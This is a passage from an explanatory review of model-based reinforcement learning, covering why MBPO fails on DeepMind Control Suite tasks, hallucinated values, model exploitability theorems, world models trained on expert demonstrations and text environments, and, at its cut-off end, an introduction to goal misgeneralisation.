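WAKER's agents learned their tasks entirely from a world model's predictions, and the main danger was a change that no training environment had included. Imagined experience can also make a policy worse when the environment stays the same. In several standard robot simulations, agents trained on a model's predictions did worse than agents that used the same learning algorithm without a model, and some of the model-trained agents learned nothing.

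Much of the evidence concerns model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a Dyna-style method that Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019).

### How MBPO works

MBPO adds a world model to soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method for continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joints. SAC trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates action-values. The actor learns to choose actions with high estimated values while keeping some randomness, so that the agent goes on exploring. MBPO repeats four stages:

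1. **Act.** The agent follows its current policy in the real environment and stores the transitions in a buffer.
2. **Train the model.** At regular intervals, it retrains an ensemble of neural networks, each on a different random sample of the buffer. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward. The variance represents noise in the environment, while differences between the networks suggest that data are scarce.
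3. **Branch.** The agent draws states from the real buffer and runs its current policy from each of them for k steps in the model, picking one network at random for every step. These transitions go into a second buffer.
4. **Learn.** SAC updates the actor and the critic on a mixture of real and imagined transitions.

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) used an ensemble of seven networks, 400 one-step rollouts per real step, and training batches containing 95% imagined data.

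Because rollouts branch from states all along the agent's past paths, the agent can learn a long task from short predictions. Janner and colleagues derived a lower limit on the policy's real return to help decide how long the rollouts should be. It equals the return calculated from the branched rollouts minus

2r_max × [γ^(k+1) × ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k × ε_π / (1 − γ) + k × ε_m / (1 − γ)]

Here r_max is the largest reward, ε_π measures how far the current policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the current policy. Extending the rollouts from k to k + 1 steps removes γ^k × ε_π / (1 − γ) from the bracket and adds ε_m / (1 − γ). The extra step therefore improves the guarantee only if ε_m is smaller than γ^k × ε_π. With γ at 0.99, ε_π at 0.1 and ε_m at 0.095, the best rollout length is six steps.

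If the designer knows the model's error only under the old policy, the bound must include a worst-case term, 2ε_π, for the change to the new one. With this term added to the model error, even one imagined step makes the bound worse. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring how its error grows in practice. They trained a model on data from one policy, then tested it on data from later policies. The error rose as the policy moved further from the original, but it rose more slowly when the model had been trained on more data.

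### From a missing record to a wrong value

The buffer of real experience determines both where the model is accurate and where rollouts start, as Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*. The policy in those rollouts is newer than most of the data, which is useful because the agent can practise its current behaviour in situations it met long ago. But a rollout can leave the data on its first step by combining a recorded state with an action the agent has never taken there, which makes the density ratio for that pair infinite.

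Suppose the agent has many records of action A in some state, where A returns 5. It has no records of action B, which would return 2, but the model wrongly predicts 7. The critic learns the value 7, and the actor starts choosing B more often in rollouts from that state. The batches then contain more and more imagined evidence for B, all of it from the same error. The critic also raises the values of earlier states that lead to this one, because it now seems to be worth 7.

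An agent that is still collecting data will soon try B and record what happens, much as Dyna-Q discovered the blocked path. But the agent also learns from many model predictions, which can outweigh this correction. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil retrained the model every 250 real steps, and the agent generated 100,000 imagined transitions in between. If the model had underestimated B instead, the error could have lasted much longer, as it did in the shortcut maze.

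### The gap between Gym and the Control Suite

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared MBPO with plain SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, with six runs of each. Both collections of simulated control tasks include hopping, walking and humanoid robots, and the tasks in the comparison use the same physics engine.

In Gym, MBPO matched or beat SAC on every task. In six of the Control Suite tasks, which involved hopping, humanoid and four-legged robots, MBPO never improved on the random policy it started with, while SAC began to learn immediately. The settings were identical, so the difference came from the imagined data. Aligned Latent Models (ALM), a Dyna-style method built on a different model-free learner, failed on the same six tasks but learned well without imagined data.

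Results on the other nine tasks varied more. According to the paper's conclusion, imagined data reduced efficiency on all 15 tasks, but the paper's more detailed account includes tasks where MBPO learned about as quickly as SAC.

The model was clearly less accurate in the failing tasks. Its typical error, as a percentage of the size of the correct answer, settled well below 25% in Gym. It stayed above 25% in the failing humanoid and four-legged tasks and above 100% in the hopping ones, even on the data the model had trained on. The researchers then tried a series of remedies:

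| Change to MBPO | Result |
|---|---|
| Less imagined data in each batch | Returns improved as the share fell, but even a little imagined data severely harmed the standing humanoid |
| 174 combinations of model settings | No consistent improvement |
| A perfect simulator instead of the learned model | The agent learned where it had failed before, but did not reliably beat SAC in four of six tasks |
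| Normalised layers in the critic | Less extreme value errors, but no consistent advantage over SAC |
| Periodic restarts of the model | No visible difference |
| Periodic restarts of the actor and critic | MBPO beat ordinary SAC in both four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same restarts did better on most tasks |

The 174 combinations took 441 runs. In the hopping robot's standing task, the best of these briefly reached a return of 93 and then collapsed, whereas SAC averaged 300 after 50,000 steps.

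Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap was fundamental and that modern techniques could not fix it. They limited this claim to the failure of one group of Dyna-style methods in the Control Suite, because DreamerV3 also trains on imagined experience and does very well there.

They also looked for differences between the two collections. Gym usually ends an episode when the robot falls, while the Control Suite lets it continue. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, MBPO failed at Gym's hopping task when falling no longer ended the episode. But it handled the two-legged walker fairly well in both collections, so this difference alone cannot explain the gap.

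### A repair for five tasks out of seven

The same researchers soon gave a more specific explanation in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), which traces the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model.

They first ruled out poor data as the cause. They trained SAC to make the humanoid stand, saved its experience and gradually fed it to MBPO's model. The real rewards were between 0 and 1 and often well above 0, but the model predicted rewards close to 0.

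The model learns to predict the reward together with dozens of numbers that describe the robot's next state, some of which vary much more than the reward. Suppose a joint's speed changes by 10 in one step. If training minimises the squared error, predicting a change of 9 adds 1 to the total, while predicting a reward of 0 instead of 0.5 adds only 0.25. Improving the speed predictions therefore reduces the total error more, and the reward has little influence on training.

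The critic then learns mostly from these false rewards. A robot that receives a reward of 0.8 on every step has a return of 80 when γ is 0.99. If the reward is 0 in 95% of the training data and 0.8 in the rest, the average is 0.04 and the return appears to be 4. The agent then has little reason to prefer standing to lying on the floor, so it collects few examples of standing. Here the model's training failed first, and its bad predictions then reduced the coverage of the agent's real experience.

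The remedy is to rescale every target, including the reward, so that they all vary by about the same amount. With this change, the reward predictions became accurate and the humanoid began to learn, though it still did worse than with SAC.

MBPO's model predicts the change from one state to the next, which is common practice because most things change little in one step. For the standing humanoid, this produced very uncertain predictions. Predicting the next state directly reduced the variance considerably.

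Barkley and Fridovich-Keil call the two changes together Fixing That Free Lunch (FTFL) and tested them on seven tasks that they now counted as complete failures. Rescaling alone improved performance modestly, and direct prediction alone left it close to random. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five tasks: standing, walking and running with the humanoid, and walking and running with the four-legged robot. MBPO also kept its strong results on all six Gym tasks with FTFL.

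The hopping robot still failed at both standing and hopping. The reading from its ground-contact sensor jumps at each landing, which a bell-shaped prediction cannot represent well. Without that sensor, FTFL matched SAC at standing but not at hopping.

The claim that the gap was fundamental therefore no longer holds for most of the tasks that prompted it. Two changes to the model's training were enough to overturn it, and none of the 174 combinations had included them. But the earlier test with a perfect simulator is still hard to explain, because the simulator makes neither of these mistakes and MBPO still did not reliably beat SAC. Prediction errors are probably not the only thing that holds MBPO back.

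### Values of places that do not exist

A small prediction error can also do a lot of damage if it leads to a state whose value the agent has never been able to learn. Dyna-style agents bootstrap, meaning they update the value of one state towards the estimated value of the next. If the next state is imaginary, its estimated value may reflect little more than how the network was initialised or how it generalises. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) propose in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* that such updates impede learning, which they call the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis.

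Borderworld is a grid with a goal in the middle and a border of squares that the agent cannot enter. The model was perfect except that it wrongly predicted the agent could move into the border. A neural network could easily make the same mistake, because "west" moves the agent one square to the left almost everywhere else. All values started at 1, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 1.

Suppose the agent is next to the western border and 20 moves from the goal, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5. Heading for the goal is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. The model predicts that "west" leads to a border square, whose value is still 1, so planning pushes the value of "west" towards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent tries to move west and bumps into the border. As in the blocked maze, this real step lowers the value of "west" by only 5%, and the next planning update raises it again. If real and planning updates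 alternate, the value ends up switching between about 0.81 and 0.86, so the agent keeps walking into the border. It can never stand on a border square, so real experience cannot correct that square's value.

The backward planning that van Hasselt and colleagues tested would change only the border square's value here, but it can lose that advantage when the agent runs the model back another step. The predicted path may go from a real square into the border and out again, and a one-step update then changes the real square's value to match the border square's.

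Aminmansour and colleagues' solution, Multi-step Predecessor Dyna, avoids this by updating each earlier state on the path towards the predicted rewards between it and the real state at the end, plus the discounted value of that real state. However far back the path goes, the agent never uses the value of an imagined state as a target.

In Borderworld, this method kept collecting reward, as did a version that ran the backward model for only one step. The three other combinations of forward or backward models with one-step or multi-step updates soon stopped improving. The researchers had designed both the model's flaw and the high starting values to cause trouble, so they also tested learned models on three simple control problems. With models trained in advance, the new method did best on all three. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the three other combinations did worse than Q-learning without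 a model. When the models kept learning during the task, the new method still led on those two, but the results were closer on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole.

A change in policy can make a backward model's predictions wrong even when the environment stays the same, whereas the correct predictions for a forward model don't depend on the policy. For example, if two squares lead to the same place and the agent starts visiting one of them more often, that square becomes the more likely predecessor. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting the model's initial data with a fixed policy.

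### When a model must misrank policies

Whether a model's errors matter depends on the policies that the agent compares. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation in these terms. Let J_T(π) be the return of policy π under the true dynamics T, and J_T′(π) its return under the model T′. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

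So π′ is better than π in the model, even though π is better in reality. Alver and Precup's performance-resembling models rule out this kind of misranking.

The main result applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, roughly a region where the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction. On such a set, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or either the model or the environment gives every policy the same return.

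The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in reality and lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change form a misranked pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the region, the real and modeled returns always rise and fall together. Because returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, the two rankings must then be identical. So a model cannot differ from reality only in harmless ways, such as by treating some unequal policies as equal.

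The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that the model and the environment use the same reward function. It also holds when the policies are limited to those within any fixed distance of the best return, so it does not depend on including bad policies. If the set of policies is finite, exploitation can sometimes be avoided, but there is no known general rule for when.

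This sounds more alarming than it is. A misranking of a millionth of a point counts, and the theorem doesn't imply that a planner will find the misranked pair. The paper therefore also asks how large a misranking can be. It builds on Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma and assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action, and let H = 1 / (1 − γ). Rearranging the paper's formula, the two policies cannot both differ by more than

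ε = H(H − 1) / (1/δ + H − 1)

When δ is 0.001 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the limit ε is 0.09 and the largest possible return is 10. Raising γ to 0.99, so that the agent plans further ahead, increases ε to 9 and the largest possible return to 100. The limit therefore rises from about 1% of the largest return to 9%.

The limit depends on the model's worst prediction for any state-action pair, so good average accuracy is not enough. If the model is completely wrong about a single pair it has no data on, δ is 1 and ε rises to 9 out of 10, even with γ at 0.9. The formula gives this result even if the pair is irrelevant to every sensible policy.

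### Stopping, filtering and penalising

Keeping rollouts short limits how far errors can accumulate, but the limit is the same everywhere. MACURA, a method from Frauenknecht and colleagues, varies the length instead. It averages the differences between the distributions that each pair of networks in the ensemble predicts, and stops a rollout when this average reaches a threshold. The agent can therefore imagine many steps ahead in familiar regions but stops almost at once in unfamiliar ones. Frauenknecht and colleagues report large improvements over earlier Dyna-style methods on standard simulated robots.

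A related method, M2AC, filters out imagined transitions that are uncertain relative to the others and reduces the rewards of those it keeps. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried both methods on the standing humanoid, and neither improved on a random policy until they applied FTFL to its model. They tested only that task, but the failure makes sense if all the networks had learned to predict a reward near zero, because they would then agree and the error would not show up as uncertainty.

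Other methods target offline learning, where the agent cannot collect any more data. MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent can still choose an uncertain action if the predicted benefit is large enough. MOReL, introduced by Kidambi and colleagues in the same year, is stricter. Its model sends the agent to a low-reward terminal state whenever a state and action are too uncertain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that MOReL has strong guarantees about how far its policy can fall short of the best one.

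These methods depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimate, since a confident mistake incurs almost no penalty.

### A small share of imagined data

MAD-TD, Voelcker and colleagues' solution for the simulated dog task, uses imagined data for only 5% of each batch, compared with 95% in MBPO. When they replaced the current policy's actions in those imagined transitions with random ones, the dog did no better than without imagined data. The benefit therefore came from covering the current policy's actions, not simply from having more transitions.

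On the dog tasks, making more updates per real step left performance flat or made it worse when the agent trained without imagined data, but performance improved or held steady with 5% imagined data. The model still had to be reasonably good. Smaller model networks reduced the benefit, and the smallest made the agent perform worse than it did with no imagined data.

If an action is missing from the real data, the model is the only source of evidence about its value, so keeping the share of imagined data low cannot protect that value estimate from the model's errors. A low share can limit how much those errors distort the estimates that real data support, because the same network stores all of them.

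The share of imagined data does not explain everything either. MAD-TD works well on the humanoid tasks, yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that even a little imagined data severely harmed MBPO on one of them. The two methods use very different models. MAD-TD's model predicts a compact latent state whose size has a fixed limit, and its training loss has separate terms for the state, the reward and the value. This design may keep much larger numbers from outweighing the reward.

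MAD-TD also updates the values of real states towards those of imagined ones, which the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis predicts will impede learning. Its success, like that of the one-step rollouts in the two-wall maze, suggests that these updates are not harmful in themselves. They seem to do harm when the model predicts states whose values the agent has not had a chance to learn.

### The price of caution

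In the earlier state with a familiar action A and an untried action B, A is worth 5, and the model estimates B at 7 with an uncertainty of 3. With λ at 1, a penalty lowers B's value to 4, so the agent chooses A. An exploration bonus of the same size would instead raise B's value to 10, so the agent would choose B.

Suppose B is really worth either 2 or 8. An agent that has to settle on one action for good should choose B only if the chance that it is worth 8 is above 50%. Suppose instead that the agent can keep learning and will return to this state in 100 episodes. If B is worth 2, trying it once loses the agent 3. If B is worth 8, the agent gains 3 in every episode, or 300 in total. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that B is worth 8 is above about 1%.

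An uncertainty penalty suits an agent that cannot collect more experience, but it keeps an agent that can explore from collecting the experience that would remove the uncertainty. The agent never tries B, so it records no data about B and the penalty stays as high as before. The data cover A increasingly well, but the density ratio for any policy that uses B remains infinite.

Short rollouts and filters interfere less with exploration. They remove imagined evidence about unfamiliar places without making those places look bad, so SAC's random actions can still lead the agent there. Another option is to train two policies on the same model, one that seeks out uncertainty while the agent gathers data and another that avoids it when mistakes matter. But this works only if the agent can explore safely. If B might break the robot, a single trial could do more harm than the remaining episodes could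 make up for.

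## World models trained on expert behaviour

If trying an unfamiliar action might break a robot, the agent can learn from recordings of an expert instead. But a good expert rarely makes a bad move, so the recordings contain little evidence of what happens after one. A planner needs that evidence because it compares many actions the expert would not have taken. Penalizing actions with uncertain outcomes can keep its plans close to the recordings, but a new goal may require combinations of actions that the expert avoided.

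Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of task shift in *AnyGoal* by training world models on demonstrations of one task and testing them on new goals in the same environment. The new goals involved states and actions that were familiar individually but had rarely occurred together in training.

### Towards the block and away from it

In Push-T, an agent moves around a flat surface and pushes a T-shaped block onto a target of the same shape. When the expert is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it. In the new task, Avoid-T, the agent must reach one of four corner regions without touching the block. Actions have the same effects in both tasks.

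Suppose the block is to the right of the agent and the expert moves right. Two rules predict the result equally well: "the agent moves in the direction of its action" and "the agent moves towards the block". The second rule ignores the action, but it makes no errors while the expert approaches the block. If the planner then evaluates a move to the left, a model that has learned the second rule still predicts that the agent will move right. It predicts the same for every other action, so the planner can't tell a good plan from a bad one. A network may also learn a mixture of the two rules, and its predictions then depend too weakly on the action.

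More generally, let T(s, a) be the true next state and π(s) the expert's action in state s. The model

T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

has no error on the expert's data, although its prediction never depends on a. For any action the expert doesn't take in s, the density ratio is infinite, and nothing in the data contradicts the model.

For example, suppose an agent and a block can each be on any square of a 100-square board, and the agent can move in eight directions. There are 80,000 combinations of agent position, block position and direction. An expert that always heads straight for the block uses one direction for each pair of positions, or about 10,000 combinations. Every square and every direction appears many times in the data, but seven eighths of the combinations never do.

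Nam and colleagues checked that their tasks had this property. For each factor, such as the agent's position or the block's angle, they required at least 95% of the test values to lie where the training data were not unusually sparse. They separately estimated how much the full combinations of factors overlapped with the training data.

Nam and colleagues also looked for the habit in LeWorldModel, one of the models they tested. They kept the state fixed, replaced the expert's action with each of nine others, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. It changed less in regions where the experts nearly always acted alike. This is consistent with the model having learned the habit, but the researchers acknowledge that low sensitivity doesn't necessarily make a prediction wrong. The measure also doesn't compare the model's response with the action's true effect.

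### Four environments and eight new goals

The tests used four simulated environments. In TwoRoom, an agent crosses between two rooms through a narrow gap, and under the new goal (TR-Route) it follows a bent path instead. Push-T has two new goals besides Avoid-T. In Stack-T, the agent lays the block across the target to form a plus shape, and in Anti-goal it pushes the block away from the target.

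In Insert-Peg, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot. The new goals are to move the arm around the target without touching the peg (Avoid-Peg) and to pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere (Extract-Peg). In Cube, an arm picks up a cube and moves it. Cube-Hop requires the arm to move and turn without moving the cube. Cube-Diagonal requires the arm to grip the cube by opposite edges instead of parallel faces.

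Nam and colleagues tested five world models that learn from images. Three are JEPA models, which predict latent states:

- LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns its image encoder and its predictor together.
- The Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) has a similar design, but its training also requires it to work out the action from consecutive latent states.
- DINO-WM uses a fixed image encoder that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of images.

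The other two generate images. DriftWorld predicts pixels directly, while IRASim predicts compressed frames and decodes them. Nam and colleagues also trained three predictors that received the true positions and angles from the simulator instead of images.

In each planning test, the goal was a state that a recorded trajectory had reached 25 steps after the start. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, refined them over 30 rounds and carried out the entire 25-step plan before planning again. It could do this at most twice. The table gives success rates in percent, with each original task above its variants. The last column is for the true-state predictor that resembles LeWM's:

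| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 |
| TR-Route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| **Push-T** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 |
| Anti-goal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 |
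| Avoid-Peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 |
| **Cube** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 |

LeWM, DINO-WM and DriftWorld did far worse in Avoid-T than in Push-T, but SMWM did just as well in both. All three true-state predictors also learned from Push-T demonstrations, yet they succeeded in at least 99% of the Avoid-T tests, so the experts' habit does not by itself prevent a model from learning how the agent moves.

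The true-state predictors did at least as well on the new tasks that didn't involve moving an object. These tasks may be easier, since the block, peg or cube only has to stay where it is. On the four tasks with contact, all the true-state predictors did worse, and so did most of the image models. Extract-Peg was especially difficult, and no model succeeded in much more than a quarter of the tests.

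### Low error, failed plans

Nam and colleagues also measured each model's prediction error over five steps and divided it by the same model's error on the original task. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubled. The ranges cover the five image models and the three true-state predictors:

| New task | Image models | True-state predictors |
|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | 0.01–1.08 | 0.01–1.03 |
| Avoid-T | 0.71–1.59 | 1.19–1.32 |
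| Avoid-Peg | 1.01–6.83 | 0.08–1.45 |
| Cube-Hop | 1.19–84 | 0.06–30 |
| Stack-T | 1.36–8.01 | 70–476 |
| Anti-goal | 1.09–4.79 | 13–52 |
| Extract-Peg | 1.09–4.43 | 3.6–54 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 0.97–5.83 | 0.58–1,026 |

These ratios are a poor guide to planning when the task involves no contact. In Avoid-T, DriftWorld's error fell by 29%, but its success rate dropped to zero. The block doesn't move in this task and the agent takes up little of the image, so a model can probably predict almost every pixel correctly and still put the agent in the wrong place. In Cube-Hop, SMWM's error rose 84-fold without reducing its success rate. Many routes lead to the goal in open space, and the planner only has to find one.

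Prediction accuracy and planning success were more closely related in tasks with contact, where fewer plans work. Even there, the ratio of new to original prediction error can mislead. The largest ratio for Stack-T, 476, came from a true-state predictor whose error rose from 0.000005 to a still small 0.0024. Its success rate fell by 22 percentage points, while LeWM's fell by 39 points, though its error rose to only eight times its original value.

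### Whether broader data would repair the failures

Nam and colleagues trained their models only on the original tasks, so the results don't show whether broader data would have fixed the failures. They argue that covering every combination of states and actions is unrealistic, and describe a case in which a model wouldn't need that coverage.

The case requires factored structure, as in ButtonGrid. Suppose the model has learned the rule for factor k to within an error of ε_k for all the values that the rule's few inputs take in the training data. If a new task uses only input values that those data cover, the total prediction error is at most

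√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

If two factors have errors of 3 and 4 millimetres, the limit on the combined error is 5 millimetres, even if the full combination of state and action is new.

While the agent moves freely on the imaginary board, its next square depends only on its position and direction, which gives 800 pairs instead of 80,000 combinations. An expert that approaches blocks in many places will cover most of these pairs, which may explain why the true-state predictors coped with Avoid-T. Once the agent touches the block, the outcome also depends on the block's position and orientation, so the training data must cover many more combinations.

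The argument assumes that the model has learned the correct rules and can detect when contact begins, but expert data alone do not guarantee either.

### Two sources of extra robot data

In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) did vary the training data, but with different tasks and models. They trained robot policies to imitate demonstrations and saved copies during training. With more training, the policies became more reliable on average but often lost the ability to succeed from difficult starting positions.

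Sun and colleagues measured this by letting a policy try k times from each starting position and counting the share of positions with at least one success. If q is the chance of success on one attempt from a given position, the result is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k over all positions. Suppose an early policy succeeds 50% of the time from one position and 30% from another, while a later policy succeeds 90% of the time from the first and never from the second. The later policy has the higher average success rate, 45% against 40%, but with ten attempts per position it scores 50% and the early policy scores about 99%.

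Coverage here means a high score over many attempts. It describes a policy's successes rather than the state-action pairs in a dataset, but a policy that can succeed from more positions is also likely to collect more varied data.

To test this, Sun and colleagues built two datasets for each of two simulated robot-arm tasks, Threading and Mug Cleanup. Both datasets for a task contained the same 200 expert demonstrations. One added 1,000 attempts by an earlier policy with higher coverage, and the other added 1,000 attempts by the final policy. They kept the failed attempts, since these also show what actions do. They then trained the same kind of world model on each dataset, with a fixed image encoder, and had each model predict three latent states in a row without correction.

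The model trained on the earlier policy's attempts had the lower error at every horizon on both tasks, but the differences were small. At the second predicted state, its error was 0.1033 versus 0.1059 on Threading (about 2.5% lower) and 0.1275 versus 0.1291 on Mug Cleanup (about 1.2% lower). Repeated training runs would be needed to rule out chance. The test episodes came from policies saved throughout training, so they may also have resembled the earlier policy's data more closely.

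The advantage was clearer in a version of Push-T with a real robot. Each dataset combined the same demonstrations with 200 attempts, and the test attempts came from policies saved between the earlier policy and the final one. The earlier policy's data improved a standard measure of image accuracy by 1.1 decibels, or roughly 22% less squared pixel error. The gain was the same for the first four predicted frames and for the next four, which the model predicted from its own output.

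Sun and colleagues report only prediction quality for these world models. They did not test whether a robot could use the models to choose better actions, and the results from Avoid-T and Cube-Hop suggest that lower error does not guarantee this. The closest test of control used critics without a world model and measured how often they put pairs of actions in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. In Threading, a critic trained with the earlier policy's attempts was right 53.4% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one trained with the final policy's attempts. In Mug Cleanup, the figures were 58.9% and 54.7%.

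### Text worlds and unfamiliar agents

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, found a similar dependence on behaviour in text-based environments. They trained language models to predict an environment's next response from the interaction history and the agent's latest action. The environments included household tasks in ALFWorld, science experiments in SciWorld and online shopping in WebShop. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o collected the training data by acting as the agent.

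One of the trained models, based on Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the next response exactly in 99.9% of cases in ALFWorld, 98.6% in SciWorld and 79.1% in WebShop. Li and colleagues then tested whether longer interactions with the model were realistic. They let an agent act inside the world model, replayed its actions in the real environment and divided the replay's success rate by the agent's usual success rate there. If an agent normally succeeds 40% of the time and its replayed actions succeed 30%, this consistency ratio is 0.75.

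The ratio was often low for weaker agents. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues attribute this to weaker agents taking actions that don't serve the task, which leads them into situations that GPT-4o's trajectories rarely included.

They tested a remedy in SciWorld by training one world model on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 from each of four agents. The total amount of data was therefore the same. These are the results for agents that supplied no training data:

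| Agent | Usual success | Ratio, GPT-4o data | Ratio, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.4% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Average | 37.2% | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Li and colleagues conclude that diverse behaviour is crucial for generalisation. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the average, because all of the gain comes from GPT-4o-mini. The other three agents average a ratio of 0.94 with either dataset. Among the four agents that supplied the mixed data, the average fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75, although a quarter of the mixed data came from Claude.

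The mixed data also changed how often the world model predicted success. With GPT-4o's data, the four unfamiliar agents succeeded in 25.9% of episodes inside the model, and in 33.3% when their actions were replayed in the real environment. With mixed data, they succeeded in 43.5% inside the model and 33.7% in the replay. The model went from underestimating success to overestimating it, while real success hardly changed.

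### Checking a purchase in advance

A model that is too optimistic can mislead an agent that relies on it before an irreversible action. In WebShop, buying a product ends the episode, so the agent can't correct a wrong choice. Li and colleagues let the agent use the world model to predict the outcome first. If the model predicted success, the agent bought the product, and otherwise it continued shopping. The table shows success rates for four of the seven agents by the maximum number of checks:

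| Agent | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents did better with checks, but allowing more checks often reduced the gain. Li and colleagues explain that repeated checks change the context in which the agent chooses its next action. This shifts its behaviour, and the world model's predictions may then match the real shop less well. GPT-4o, whose trajectories had trained the world model, was the only agent that clearly kept improving up to 50 checks. This fits the explanation, though some of the smaller differences between agents could be chance.

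False approvals may also limit the benefit. Suppose the model approves 90% of correct purchases and 20% of wrong ones. If 30% of the products an agent considers are correct, about 66% of the approved purchases will be correct. After several rejections, the agent may be left with less promising products, of which only 10% are correct. Then only 33% of approved purchases will be correct. This could explain why extra checks add little, but not why they sometimes reduce success.

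### Missing data or the wrong architecture

An error comes from missing data when several models fit the recorded transitions equally well but disagree about the new case. It comes from the architecture when the data determine the answer but the model cannot represent it. A training method can also fail to find an answer that the architecture could represent. These causes overlap, because when the data allow several answers, the architecture and training method determine which one the network gives.

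Changing the data while keeping the model the same isolates the effect of the data. Sun and colleagues did this with the two policies, and Li and colleagues did it with the mixed trajectories. Neither experiment shows how much error would remain if the data covered everything the agent needed.

The AnyGoal tests mostly varied the model instead. LeWM and SMWM share the same basic architecture, but LeWM's success rate in Avoid-T was 27% and SMWM's was 85%, so neither the architecture nor the expert data made LeWM's failure there unavoidable. The difference in training objective is a likely cause. LeWM also received three past frames, while SMWM received only one, which might have made it easier for LeWM to continue the agent's earlier motion and ignore the action.

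Replacing images with true states shows whether the problem lies in interpreting the scene or in predicting movement. In Avoid-T, predictors given true states succeeded, which suggests that the problem lies in the image encoders. This doesn't prove that the encoders were badly designed, because a new arrangement of agent and block also produces an unfamiliar image. In TwoRoom, only the agent's position changes, and the training images cover the positions in TR-Route. LeWM still dropped from 89% to 81% and DriftWorld from 90% to 73%, so unfamiliar images cannot explain those losses.

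It is unclear why all the true-state predictors got worse on the contact tasks. They may have lacked the right data, or all three networks may have represented contact poorly. Researchers could test this by adding transitions from the new tasks to the training data and retraining the same models. If the error then fell to its original level on separate test episodes, missing data would be the likely cause. If it stayed high even on the added transitions, the architecture or training method would be at fault, as when MBPO failed to fit its own training data for the hopping robot. Planning with the true simulator would show how much of the drop in success was due to harder tasks.

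In WebShop, part of the problem was that the world model had no information about which products the real shop would return for a search. When Li and colleagues started it with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

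## Agents that learn the wrong goal

A world model trained on expert recordings can learn "the agent moves towards the block" instead of "the agent moves as commanded", because both rules fit the data. An agent can make the same kind of mistake about its reward. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, then "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward, and nothing in training shows the agent which one its designer meant.

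Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent after conditions change but pursues a goal that coincided with the reward only during training. For example, an agent may still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies but reliably end up in the wrong place. In the two-wall mazes, by contrast, the agent had the right goal but chose bad moves towards it.

### Coins that move

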